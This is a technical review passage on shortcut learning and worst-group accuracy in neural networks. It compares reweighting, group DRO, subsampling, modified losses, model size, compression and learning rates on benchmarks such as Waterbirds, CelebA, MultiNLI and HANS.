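Sagawa and colleagues concluded that there may be a tension between using large models and using all the data, because doing both seemed incompatible with good worst-group accuracy. But in their earlier work, a strongly penalised ResNet-50 trained with group DRO on all of CelebA reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy. This suggests that a large model can use all the data as long as it doesn't fit the data perfectly.

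### Weights that change during training

Group DRO adjusts its weights during training, so a theorem about fixed weights doesn't cover it. Zhai and colleagues extended the argument to what they call generalised reweighting, in which each example's weight can change at every step. ERM, reweighting and group DRO are all special cases.

Their first result concerns linear models with the squared loss, $\tfrac12(\theta\cdot x-y)^2$, and more parameters than examples. The gradient on an example is a multiple of its input x, so every update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to θ. The weights change only the proportions in that combination. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one θ that training can reach fits all the labels.

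For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), their labels are 1 and −1, and all parameters start at zero. No update can change the third parameter, and fitting the labels requires the first two to be 1 and −1. A large weight on the second example makes the second parameter reach −1 sooner, but the final model is the same.

For the logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that the linear model again approaches the maximum-margin separator if the weights settle on positive constants and the learning rate is small enough. They did not prove that group DRO's weights settle, but tested this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using the squared loss. The weights did settle, and ERM, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

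This result doesn't apply to subsampling, because subsampling gives the discarded examples a weight of exactly zero. The final model doesn't have to fit them, so it can differ from a model trained on all the examples.

The results for neural networks assume that the networks are extremely wide. Such a network changes so little during training that a linear model approximates it well. With the squared loss, the difference between its predictions under ERM and under generalised reweighting shrinks to zero as the width grows. With the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit and the approximation fails, so the result for that loss covers only networks trained with a penalty on large parameters.

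Zhai and colleagues also showed that a penalty changes the predictions little if the network still fits the training data closely. For very wide networks with the squared loss, if the training loss falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a constant times √ε. In the digit experiment, the three methods still reached the same parameters with a penalty strength of λ = 0.1, but not with λ = 10.

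### Early stopping and strong penalties

Early stopping and strong penalties both keep the parameter vector short. A weight w is equivalent to a margin of ln(w)/c, where c is the length of that vector, so limiting c preserves the weight's effect. Byrd and Lipton's results support this explanation. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of the weights, while dropout, which doesn't limit their size, did not.

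Training can also take a long time to approach the maximum-margin limit. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the distance from the limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. At this rate, the bound takes a million steps to fall to half its value at 1,000 steps. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) accordingly argues that the limit is a poor guide to training runs of ordinary length. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment with BERT, the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to lose their influence, compared with the usual three or four passes of training.

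In practice, long training runs can make worst-group accuracy collapse. LaBonte and colleagues found this on CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, when they used weighting or resampling to balance the classes. They attribute the collapse to overfitting the minority group within the rarer class, whose examples get very large weights or appear very often. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports a similar collapse on both datasets when the weights balanced the groups instead of the classes.

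Stopping early or adding a penalty gives the weights an effect, but its size is hard to predict. In classical statistics, an example with a weight of 10 counts as much as ten ordinary examples, but in a large network its influence also depends on the penalty and the length of training. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose a penalty that produces the intended weighting, and offer no rule.

However, Byrd and Lipton found that the weights still affected a ResNet with batch normalisation after 1,000 passes. The effect vanished when they removed the batch normalisation, but they could not identify the mechanism. Batch normalisation may also help explain group DRO's 17-point lead over ERM in the standard runs on Waterbirds, since ResNet-50 uses it too, though nobody has tested this directly.

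### Losses that keep the weights relevant

The weights drop out because the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the score grows. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a loss that has a heavier tail. Above a certain score, theirs falls like a power of the score, $1/s^{\alpha}$. The weighted total for a long parameter vector is then approximately

$$\sum_i\frac{w_i}{(c\,m_i)^{\alpha}}=\frac{1}{c^{\alpha}}\sum_i\frac{w_i}{m_i^{\alpha}}.$$

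The length c is now a common factor, so it cannot change which direction is best. With α = 1, separator A from the earlier table has a weighted sum of 1/0.5 + 19/0.5 = 40, and separator B has 1/0.3 + 19/0.8 ≈ 27. B has the smaller sum, so it remains better however long training lasts. Without the weight, the sums would be 4 and 4.6, and A would be better.

Wang and colleagues proved that this can affect accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other. In their setting, if the imbalance is severe, the maximum-margin separator has an error of at least 1/8 on balanced test data, while the error under the new loss can tend to zero. The best weights are larger than usual. If one class is 10 times as common as the other, the weight in the theorem is about 1,000, the cube of the ratio, to keep the two classes' contributions to the gradient balanced. The theorem is about rare classes and has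 no spurious feature.

They also trained a ResNet-50 without regularisation on 2% of CelebA, where the smallest group had only 33 images, and continued training after it reached 100% training accuracy. Weights made little difference with the standard loss, but with the heavier-tailed loss they significantly improved accuracy on a group-balanced test set, and squaring them improved it further. Subsampling with the standard loss was also highly competitive.

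Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, kept the exponential tail and changed the margins instead. For a score f(x), their loss is

$$\omega_g\,\log\!\Big(1+e^{\iota_g}\,e^{-\Delta_g\,y f(x)}\Big),$$

with three numbers for each group. The first, $\omega_g$, is an ordinary weight, $\iota_g$ is an additive adjustment, and $\Delta_g$ multiplies the score. In a linear model that fits all its data, the first two drop out for the same reason as before. The multiplier survives because it grows in importance along with the score. A group with half the multiplier needs twice the margin to reach the same loss, so rare groups should get small multipliers.

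For Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues set $\Delta_g$ to the ratio of the group's size to the largest group's, raised to the power 0.3. This gives waterbirds on land a multiplier of 0.29, so their target margin is about 3.5 times that of landbirds on land. They trained a ResNet-50 for 300 passes through the data and averaged its final accuracy over ten runs.

| | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| **ERM** | 68.1% |
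| **Additive adjustment only** | 70.1% |
| **Multiplier only** | 75.4% |
| **Both adjustments** | 76.7% |
| **Group DRO** | 75.2% |
| **Group DRO with multiplier** | 79.9% |

The additive adjustment alone was hardly better than ERM, given that the standard deviation between runs was mostly about 2 points. This is what the theory predicts. The multiplier helped, both alone and with group DRO. Ordinary group DRO again beat ERM at the end of a long run, which the linear theory does not predict.

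At the start of training, when all scores are zero, a multiplier has the same effect on the gradient as a weight, so a small multiplier reduces the influence of the rare group. The additive adjustment counteracts this and speeds up training.

None of these networks matched the worst-group accuracy of over 84% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group DRO and a strong penalty. The set-ups differ, and Kini and colleagues did not tune the exponent, but changing the loss has not removed the need for regularisation on Waterbirds.

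### When discarding data helps

Subsampling does not always improve the maximum-margin separator. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) found in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* that whether it helps depends on the tails of the data, meaning how far the most unusual examples lie from their group's centre. The separator depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, which are usually outliers, and a larger group tends to have more extreme outliers.

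In their two-dimensional version, the core feature has mean μ for one label and −μ for the other, and the spurious feature has mean ψ or −ψ depending on the attribute. Each majority group has p examples and each minority group has m. Let $R_p$ and $R_m$ be the distances from a group's centre to its furthest example, and treat them as the same in all directions. For a separator with direction $(u_{\text{core}},u_{\text{spu}})$, the smallest margin is then roughly

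$$\min\big(\mu u_{\text{core}}+\psi u_{\text{spu}}-R_p,\;\;\mu u_{\text{core}}-\psi u_{\text{spu}}-R_m\big).$$

The first term belongs to the majority groups and the second to the minority groups. If $R_p=R_m$, any use of the spurious feature lowers one of the terms, so the best separator ignores it. If $R_p$ is larger, the majority's outliers lie closest to the boundary. Tilting the separator towards the spurious feature moves the boundary away from them, and the minority groups have margin to spare. The best tilt makes the two terms equal:

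$$u_{\text{spu}}=\frac{R_p-R_m}{2\psi}.$$

If the radii differ enough, the separator ends up where it would be without the minority examples.

With normally distributed features, the furthest example tends to lie further out in a larger group. The largest group in Waterbirds has 3,498 examples and the smallest has 56. About one example in 3,498 lies more than 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, while about one in 56 lies more than 2.1 above it. Groups of these sizes would therefore have noticeably different radii, and subsampling would make them equal. With uniformly distributed features, which have a fixed limit, groups of both sizes reach almost to that limit, so their radii are already nearly equal and subsampling gains nothing.

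This explanation doesn't require memorisation through noise features, but it doesn't easily account for large failures. If μ is 4 standard deviations and ψ is 2, the formula gives the spurious feature a weight of about 0.34, and the minority error rises from 0.003% to 0.1%. The relative increase is large, but the error is still tiny compared with those of networks trained on Waterbirds. The low-dimensional theory requires groups that a line can separate almost perfectly, which is rarely possible with real images without memorisation.

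Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested subsampling on real images. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 by ERM and then retrained only its last layer on a group-balanced subsample. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when they reduced the network's 2,048 final features to four, a setting closer to the low-dimensional theory. The features had tails, but the researchers suggest only that these tails might contribute to subsampling's success.

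They compared against ERM, so their results don't show whether the benefit came from discarding data in particular or from balancing the groups, which can be done in other ways. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* compares the balancing methods directly. On CelebA, it reports that retraining the last layer on a subsample consistently worked better than retraining it with extra weight on the rare groups or with repeated copies of their examples.

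## Does a smaller network help under ordinary training?

Under ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), smaller networks have mostly done no better on the worst group than larger ones, and have sometimes done worse. Sagawa and colleagues report ERM versions of their size experiments in the appendix of their overparameterisation paper, using the same ten-layer ResNets and random-feature models and changing only the objective.

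| | Best average accuracy | Size of the best model on average | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | 95.4% | Width 96 | Below 50% at every size |
| **Waterbirds** | 95.8% | 6,000 features | About 56% |
| **Simulated data** | 91.0% | 9,000 features | Below 52% at every size |

Average accuracy improved with size, and the models with the highest average accuracy were all large enough to fit every training example. On the worst group, no size did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the simulation, a rule based only on the spurious values averages 90%, and the best model averaged only one point higher.

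*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes models that students trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) and tuned using average validation accuracy. Many of these models classified all their minority training examples correctly, yet in several cases worst-group accuracy on new data was below 10%.

### More architectures and tasks

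Pham and colleagues tested the effect of model size under ERM much more broadly. They varied depth using ResNets of 18 to 152 layers and VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers. They varied width using MobileNet, a compact design for phones, and ResNet-18, which ranged from a quarter of its usual width to its full width. For text, they varied the width and depth of BERT. The ResNets and BERT models started from either pretrained or random weights.

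The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI, hair colour on CelebA and a second CelebA task, in which the label is whether the person wears lipstick and the spurious attribute is whether they wear earrings. The smallest group in the second CelebA task, people with earrings but no lipstick, has 4,516 of the 162,770 training images. The researchers trained each network until it fitted nearly all its training data, and averaged each group's error over the last ten passes to reduce noise.

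Larger pretrained networks did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Size made little difference on the two CelebA tasks or for any of the networks that started from random weights. The abstract reports no harm from size in any set-up, but the conclusion limits this to "almost all" set-ups.

Replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152 on Waterbirds reduced worst-group error by "approximately 18.39%". This is the only figure the paper gives for the improvement, and it could mean percentage points or a share of the original error. Elsewhere the paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for ERM on Waterbirds, an error of about 60%. From that baseline, cutting error by 18.39 points would raise accuracy to about 58%, while a relative reduction of 18.39% would raise it to about 51%.

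Both gains are much smaller than what tuning can achieve. With extensive tuning, Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with ERM. Pham and colleagues used the same settings for every model in a series, so some of the trend may reflect how well those settings suited each size.

The improvement may also have come from pretraining rather than size. A larger pretrained network has already learned different things from a smaller one, and size made no clear difference when training started from random weights. LaBonte and colleagues later found that the benefit of larger pretrained models also depends on balancing the classes.

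*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also provides some direct evidence on depth. It compared networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, and measured how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and the late layers by losing the core one. Since the shortcut was spread through the whole network, a shallower design could not avoid it by leaving out a single block of layers.

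### Why reweighting gives a different answer

These results are consistent with larger networks doing worse on the worst group under reweighting, because the two objectives differ mainly in how they affect small models. The smallest CelebA network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4% with reweighting, while no network reached 50% with ERM. The gap arises because only reweighting heavily penalizes a small network for errors on the minority.

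The choice of objective matters much less for large models. On Waterbirds, the reweighted models that fitted all the data reached 57.6% at best, close to the 56% under ERM. Increasing model size therefore removes the benefit of the weights, which ERM does not use.

Most of the networks that Pham and colleagues compared were also large enough to fit nearly all their training data, so the comparison included few small ones. They did include very small models when they repeated Sagawa and colleagues' two experiments under ERM. Worst-group accuracy rose slightly with size and levelled off near 50% for Waterbirds and hair colour, with no sign that less capacity helped, even among the smallest models.

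### Compressed networks

People often get a small model by compressing a large one, for example to run it on a phone. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, using ResNet-18 and the hair-colour task on CelebA. They compressed the network by pruning, which sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. During ordinary training of 10,000 steps, they pruned every 500 steps from step 1,000 to step 9,000, until 30% to 99% of the weights were zero, depending on the run.

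Average accuracy fell only slightly at first, from 94.7% without pruning to 94.1% with 90% of the weights removed and 93.4% with 95% removed. The table shows how removing 95% of the weights affected each group, averaged over ten networks.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | Relative increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blond men** | 37.4% | 32.1% | −5.3 | 8% |
| **Blond women** | 80.9% | 73.2% | −7.7 | 40% |
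| **Men not blond** | 99.1% | 98.6% | −0.5 | 50% |
| **Women not blond** | 95.9% | 95.6% | −0.3 | 6% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression sacrifices accuracy on rare attributes to preserve it overall. Their main evidence is in the last two rows, where errors rose by 50% among men and 6% among women. But non-blond men make up about two-fifths of the training set, and their accuracy fell by only half a point. Blond men, the rarest group, lost fewer points of accuracy than blond women.

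Pruning lowered worst-group accuracy about four times as much as average accuracy. It is less clear that pruning made the networks rely more on gender, because the accuracy gap between blond women and blond men narrowed slightly, from 44 points to 41. The pruned networks were worse at recognising blond hair, the rarer of the two labels, on both women and men.

Compression has also had mixed effects on language models. In *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) fine-tuned BERT by ERM with 18 compression methods and settings. They used MultiNLI, CivilComments and SCOTUS. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and the attribute is whether it mentions a demographic identity. SCOTUS contains US Supreme Court opinions labeled by legal area, and the attribute is whether the decision was liberal or conservative.

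Some of the small models came from distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. They were distilled before fine-tuning, so they were already small when they learned the task. The table gives worst-group accuracy for one such family, with average accuracy in brackets.

| | Parameters | MultiNLI | CivilComments | SCOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT-Base** | 109 million | 64.1% (82.6%) | 52.2% (93.0%) | 50.4% (82.6%) |
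| **BERT-Medium** | 41 million | 55.5% (79.0%) | 55.0% (92.7%) | 38.2% (80.5%) |
| **BERT-Small** | 29 million | 47.4% (75.9%) | 55.4% (92.7%) | 40.8% (79.1%) |
| **BERT-Mini** | 11 million | 40.5% (72.6%) | 56.5% (92.6%) | 0.0% (75.1%) |
| **BERT-Tiny** | 4 million | 19.3% (64.9%) | 54.3% (92.0%) | 0.0% (63.0%) |

On MultiNLI, smaller models did much worse on the worst group, and the trend was similar in a two-label version of the task. The worst-group scores of zero on SCOTUS are weaker evidence, because the smallest of the dataset's 22 groups has only three test cases and a few wrong answers are enough to produce a zero.

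CivilComments is the only dataset on which smaller models did better. Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT-Base overfits this dataset easily, and that a smaller size acts as regularisation. Alternatively, the smaller models may have labelled more comments as toxic without relying less on the identity terms. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, and the two minority groups that improved, toxic comments with and without an identity term, make up the whole toxic class. Average accuracy fell at the same time, so accuracy on non-toxic comments must have fallen.

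The method of compression sometimes mattered more than the final size. Quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision, reduced two versions of BERT to 183 megabytes each. The version quantised after training scored 35.2% on the worst group of CivilComments, while the version trained to account for quantisation scored 60.2%.

Mild pruning can improve worst-group accuracy under ordinary training, but heavier pruning can shrink or reverse the gain. When Gee and colleagues removed 40% of BERT's individual connections, worst-group accuracy rose by 3 points on MultiNLI and 6 on CivilComments. When they removed 80%, it was 24 points lower than the unpruned model's on MultiNLI and 1 point higher on CivilComments.

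### Complex tasks and noisy tasks

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, used synthetic data to test how the effect of network size depends on the task. Each example is a point in the plane with a label and a spurious attribute. In most of the training data the attribute equals the label, and in the rest it is independent of the label. The networks had two to four layers of 10 to 100 units. They measured reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in accuracy from test data where the attribute equals the label to test data where it is independent of the label.

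In the easy task, the points fall in circles that a straight line can separate by label. Standard ERM was robust until the attribute matched the label in about 99% of the training data, and even then accuracy fell by only about 1%, whatever the size of the network.

In the difficult task, the core feature still predicts every label, but the boundary has twisted arms like a windmill's. Here larger networks relied less on the shortcut. For a network of fixed size, reliance increased as the boundary became more complex. This fits the simplicity argument, under which a small network that can represent the shortcut but not the core rule would rely on the shortcut.

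In the third task, which Sreekumar and Boddeti call impossible, the core feature cannot predict every label. The circles have a radius of 2 and their centres lie 1.5 from the line that separates the labels, so each circle crosses the line. When the attribute equals the label, only two circles remain, in opposite corners, with their centres 4.24 apart. These circles do not touch, so a network that uses both features can separate them perfectly. On this task, larger networks relied more on the shortcut, especially when few training examples contradicted it, but accuracy dropped by only about 1.5% to 3%.

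For the difficult and impossible tasks, Sreekumar and Boddeti drew each batch either entirely from the data where the attribute matches the label or entirely from the rest. This is closer to balancing the groups than to plain ERM, so these results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than the paper's framing suggests.

These results fit the explanation based on counting exceptions. In the difficult task, the core rule leaves no exceptions to memorise, so the shortcut offers no advantage to a network with enough capacity to learn that rule. In the impossible task, the core rule leaves some exceptions. A rule that also uses the shortcut leaves fewer, and a large network can memorise those. Whether extra capacity helps may therefore depend on whether the core feature is complex or noisy.

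### How a very wide model comes to use the shortcut

Bombari and Mondelli worked out mathematically why wide models trained by ERM can rely on a shortcut even without any penalty on their parameters. Suppose each example has core features x, spurious features z and a label y that depends only on x. Their measure of reliance is the covariance

$$\mathcal{C}=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x},z),\,y\big),$$

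where $\tilde{x}$ comes from an unrelated example, as when a truck replaces a boat against the same blue background. If the model ignores the background, the covariance is zero.

**Linear regression without a penalty.** Let each row of the matrix X hold the core and spurious features of one training example, and let the labels be $X\theta^*+\varepsilon$, where ε is random noise. The true parameters θ* give the spurious features a weight of zero. If there are more examples than features, the model that minimises the squared error is

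$$\hat\theta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top(X\theta^*+\varepsilon)=\theta^*+(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon.$$

Any weight on the spurious features comes from the second term. The noise averages zero and is independent of the features, so the second term and the reliance also average zero. In a single dataset, the noise leaves some weight on the spurious features, but the resulting reliance is close to zero when there are many features and far more examples than features.

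**Adding a penalty.** In the earlier example with one feature of each kind and a correlation of ρ between them, a penalty λ gives the spurious feature a weight b, and the reliance is

$$\mathcal{C}=\rho\,b=\frac{\lambda\rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}.$$

For ρ = 0.9, this gives the following values:

| Penalty λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliance** | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

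Reliance rises until λ equals √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.44 here. It then falls, because a very strong penalty shrinks all the weights so much that the model's output hardly varies.

With many features, Bombari and Mondelli show that the reliance is close to

$$\theta^{*\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}P_z\,\Sigma\,\theta^*.$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the features, and $P_z$ keeps only the spurious ones. τ is the penalty adjusted for the limited data. With n examples and 2d features, it lies between λ and λ/(1 − 2d/n). If τ is zero, Σ and (Σ + τI)⁻¹ cancel, and the expression is zero because θ* has no weight on the spurious features.

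The penalty makes the model less sensitive to noise in the labels. When λ is small, the error from noise falls in proportion to λ, while the error from shrinking the true weights grows only with λ², so a small penalty lowers the test loss on data with the same correlations as the training set. But reliance on the shortcut also grows in proportion to λ, so the model starts to use the shortcut even as its average accuracy improves. Bombari and Mondelli prove that tuning λ for test loss leaves some of this reliance, assuming enough data and uncorrelated core features of equal variance.

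**From a wide model to a penalty.** Their wide model uses p random features. Each is a random combination of the inputs passed through a nonlinear function φ, and training adjusts only the weights on these features. The function φ can be split into a linear part of strength $\mu_1$ and a nonlinear remainder of strength $\tilde\mu$. If Φ is the matrix of random features for the training examples and p is much larger than n, then

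$$\frac{\Phi\Phi^\top}{p}\approx\mu_1^2\,\frac{XX^\top}{2d}+\tilde\mu^2 I.$$

Each entry of this matrix measures how similar two training examples are under the model. The first term is the similarity a linear model would use. The second term adds only to each example's similarity with itself, so the model can use it to fit one example without affecting the rest. The noise features in Sagawa and colleagues' linear model allowed memorisation in the same way.

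A penalty in linear regression also adds a multiple of the identity matrix to XX⊤. The wide model therefore makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with the effective penalty

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda.$$

The first term is positive even when λ is zero. The nonlinear part absorbs some of each training label, so the linear part does not have to fit the labels exactly, just as if it had a penalty. In one experiment with d = 400 and n = 2,000, tanh had a ratio $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ of about 0.1, which gives an effective penalty of about 0.04 without any explicit one, and the model relied on the spurious features. With a function closer to linear, with a ratio of about 0.01, this reliance almost disappeared.

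The number of parameters p appears only in the second term, and a larger p makes that term smaller. Adding width to a very wide model with an explicit penalty therefore weakens the effective penalty, which can reduce reliance on the shortcut. Without an explicit penalty, adding width makes no difference. The theorem requires p to be much larger than n, so it cannot show whether a small model would do better than a wide one. Leaving out the penalty protects linear regression from the shortcut, but the theorem shows that it does not protect a wide model in the same way.

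Deep networks can also respond to a penalty differently from the linear model, which relied most on the shortcut under an intermediate penalty. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with an added shortcut that had a correlation of 0.95 with the label. A weak penalty left the network relying on the shortcut, and a strong one stopped it from learning much. An intermediate penalty gave the best accuracy on clean images, about 58%. Unlike the linear model, the deep network learned the shortcut first and needed some penalty to stop relying on it.

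### The learning rate as a hidden cause

The learning rate, the size of each training step, can change the effect of a network's size. For *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained networks by ERM at many learning rates, in most cases until the networks fitted all their training data. Higher rates generally made the networks rely less on shortcuts, up to the rate at which training became unstable.

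Three of their datasets combine an easy, spurious cue with a harder feature that determines the label. In Colored MNIST, the label is a handwritten digit and the cue is its colour. In Double MNIST, each image has two digits, and the brighter one is the cue. In MNIST-CIFAR, each image pairs a photograph, which determines the label, with a digit, which is the cue. The cue is misleading in 2.5% of the training images in the first two datasets and 10% in the third. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates, on test data where the cue does not help predict the label.

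| | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18** | 68.3–91.5% | 85.4–95.6% | 26.2–47.5% |
| **ResNet-50** | 55.7–86.4% | 42.0–95.7% | 23.3–34.4% |
| **Wide ResNet-101** | 61.6–85.3% | 43.1–96.1% | 24.9–33.5% |

On Double MNIST, the two larger networks were more than 40 points worse than ResNet-18 when each network used its worst learning rate, but slightly better when each used its best. Someone who compared the three at a single low rate could easily conclude that larger size causes reliance on shortcuts. On MNIST-CIFAR, however, ResNet-18 was clearly better even when each network used its best rate, so the learning rate does not explain every difference between small and large networks.

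Barsbey and colleagues note that the learning rate mattered more for more expressive models. On Colored MNIST, accuracy varied across learning rates by about 3 points for a simple fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50. The even larger Wide ResNet-101 did not fully fit the pattern, with a range of 24 points.

Their explanation is that a high learning rate makes ERM behave somewhat like reweighting. Early in training, the network learns the shortcut and misclassifies the examples that contradict it. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in these wrong answers. Suppose 5 of every 100 examples contradict the shortcut, and the network gives every example a score of size k in the direction of the shortcut. The logistic loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᵏ) on each example that fits the shortcut and log(1 + eᵏ) on each one that contradicts it.

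| Size of the score k | Loss on a matching example | Loss on a misleading example | Misleading examples' share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.313 | 1.31 | 18% |
| **3** | 0.049 | 3.05 | 77% |
| **5** | 0.007 | 5.01 | 98% |

As the outputs grow, the 5% of examples that are misleading dominate the loss, and the updates push the network away from the shortcut. With small steps, the outputs grow more slowly, and the network can memorise the misleading examples before they have this effect. Consistent with this, the networks in which misleading examples reached the largest share of the loss during training also had the highest test accuracy. This is a correlation across training runs, and the researchers say there is still no complete explanation.

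The same high learning rates made the networks easier to compress. Barsbey and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the units from a ResNet-18 trained on Colored MNIST. Averaged over these levels, the network kept about 25% of its accuracy at the worst learning rate and 77% at the best. So a large network can depend on relatively few of its units and also rely less on the shortcut.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much a network will rely on a shortcut. A compressible network's robustness also need not come from being small in any sense, because the learning rate can produce both compressibility and robustness. Some learning rates were high enough to improve accuracy and make pruning easier but too low to make the network's internal activity sparser, so sparse activity is unlikely to be the cause of the robustness.

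The gains were smaller on natural images. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained Swin Transformer, a more recent kind of image classifier, ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% depending on the learning rate. Both figures are far below the 88.9% that group DRO reached with a ResNet-50. Tuning the learning rate therefore does not replace group labels on CelebA, but researchers comparing network sizes need to tune it separately for each network before they attribute a difference to the number of parameters.

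## Why do some methods use small models to find shortcuts, and others to avoid them?

Some methods train a weak model to identify the examples a shortcut can solve, then train a stronger model with more emphasis on the rest. Unlike reweighting, subsampling and group DRO, these methods need no group labels for the training data. They assume that the weak model will rely on the shortcut, which is the opposite of the idea that smaller models avoid shortcuts.

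*Learning from Failure* (2020) gives the usual reasoning for using a small model to find shortcuts. In its experiments, a spurious attribute did harm only when it was easier to learn than the core feature, and networks first fitted the examples that agreed with the shortcut. A model that cannot learn much should therefore get those examples right and the minority examples wrong. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) describes this assumption as the basis of most methods that work without group labels. A small model is one way to apply it, and *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists others, such as a small training set, fewer passes through the data or a different loss function.

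### The HANS test

Researchers have tested several of these methods on MultiNLI, where labels correlate with word overlap as well as negation words. If the second sentence uses only words from the first, the right label is usually entailment. A model can therefore guess entailment without working out who did what to whom. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the HANS test set to detect this shortcut. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second.

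HANS also covers two narrower forms of the shortcut, in which the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete grammatical unit within it. It has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%.

The MultiNLI training set has 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI in the ordinary way. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it gave the wrong one. BERT did somewhat better than the others, but it scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. Other tests had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure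 to the training data rather than to the model's capacity.

### Learning from a small model's mistakes

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used TinyBERT, a BERT with 4 million parameters, as the weak model. They fine-tuned it on MultiNLI by ERM and then froze it. While training the main model, BERT-Base (110 million parameters), they multiplied the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaled the results to add up to 1, a technique called a product of experts. At test time they used the main model alone.

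With two labels, let $p_m$ and $p_w$ be the probabilities that the main and weak models give the right one. The combined probability is

$$p=\frac{p_m\,p_w}{p_m\,p_w+(1-p_m)(1-p_w)}.$$

The loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the main model's score has size 1 − p. Suppose the main model gives the right label a probability of 0.7. How much it learns from the example then depends on the weak model:

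| Weak model's probability | Combined probability | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| **0.95** | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| **0.50** | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **0.05** | 0.11 | 0.89 |

If the weak model gives every class equal probability, training is the same as ERM. An example that the weak model gets confidently wrong produces a gradient about 40 times as large as one it gets confidently right. The method therefore resembles reweighting, but it uses the weak model's mistakes instead of group labels.

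Sanh and colleagues averaged their results over six runs. They also tried adding the ordinary loss to the product loss, with a weight of 0.3.

| | MultiNLI | HANS, shortcut holds | HANS, shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TinyBERT, ERM** | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| **BERT-Base, ERM** | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| **BERT-Base, product** | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| **BERT-Base, product and ordinary loss** | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

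The product raised accuracy by 30 points where the shortcut fails and lowered it by 17 points where the shortcut holds. Average accuracy over both halves of HANS rose from 62% to 69%. The main model had learned to distinguish the two kinds of pair somewhat better, but much of the 30-point gain came from predicting entailment less often.

The two ERM rows are direct evidence that the small model relied more on word overlap. Sanh and colleagues also examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got confidently wrong. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the sentences shared at least five words. Both shortcuts were already known in MultiNLI, but the researchers did not sort BERT-Base's mistakes the same way for comparison.

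### When the weak model is too strong

Sanh and colleagues then varied the weak model from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak model grew, the main model's accuracy on the hard half of HANS, where the shortcut fails, rose up to a point, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell slightly at first and then steeply. With the largest weak model, the main model scored 97% on the hard half, but only 3% on the half where the shortcut holds and 28% on MultiNLI. Sanh and colleagues describe training this pair jointly, although their standard method freezes the weak model.

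The main model got its 97% by labelling almost every HANS pair as non-entailment, which does not require reasoning about the sentences. Its average over both halves was therefore 50%, the same as guessing. On MultiNLI, which has three labels, it did worse than guessing.

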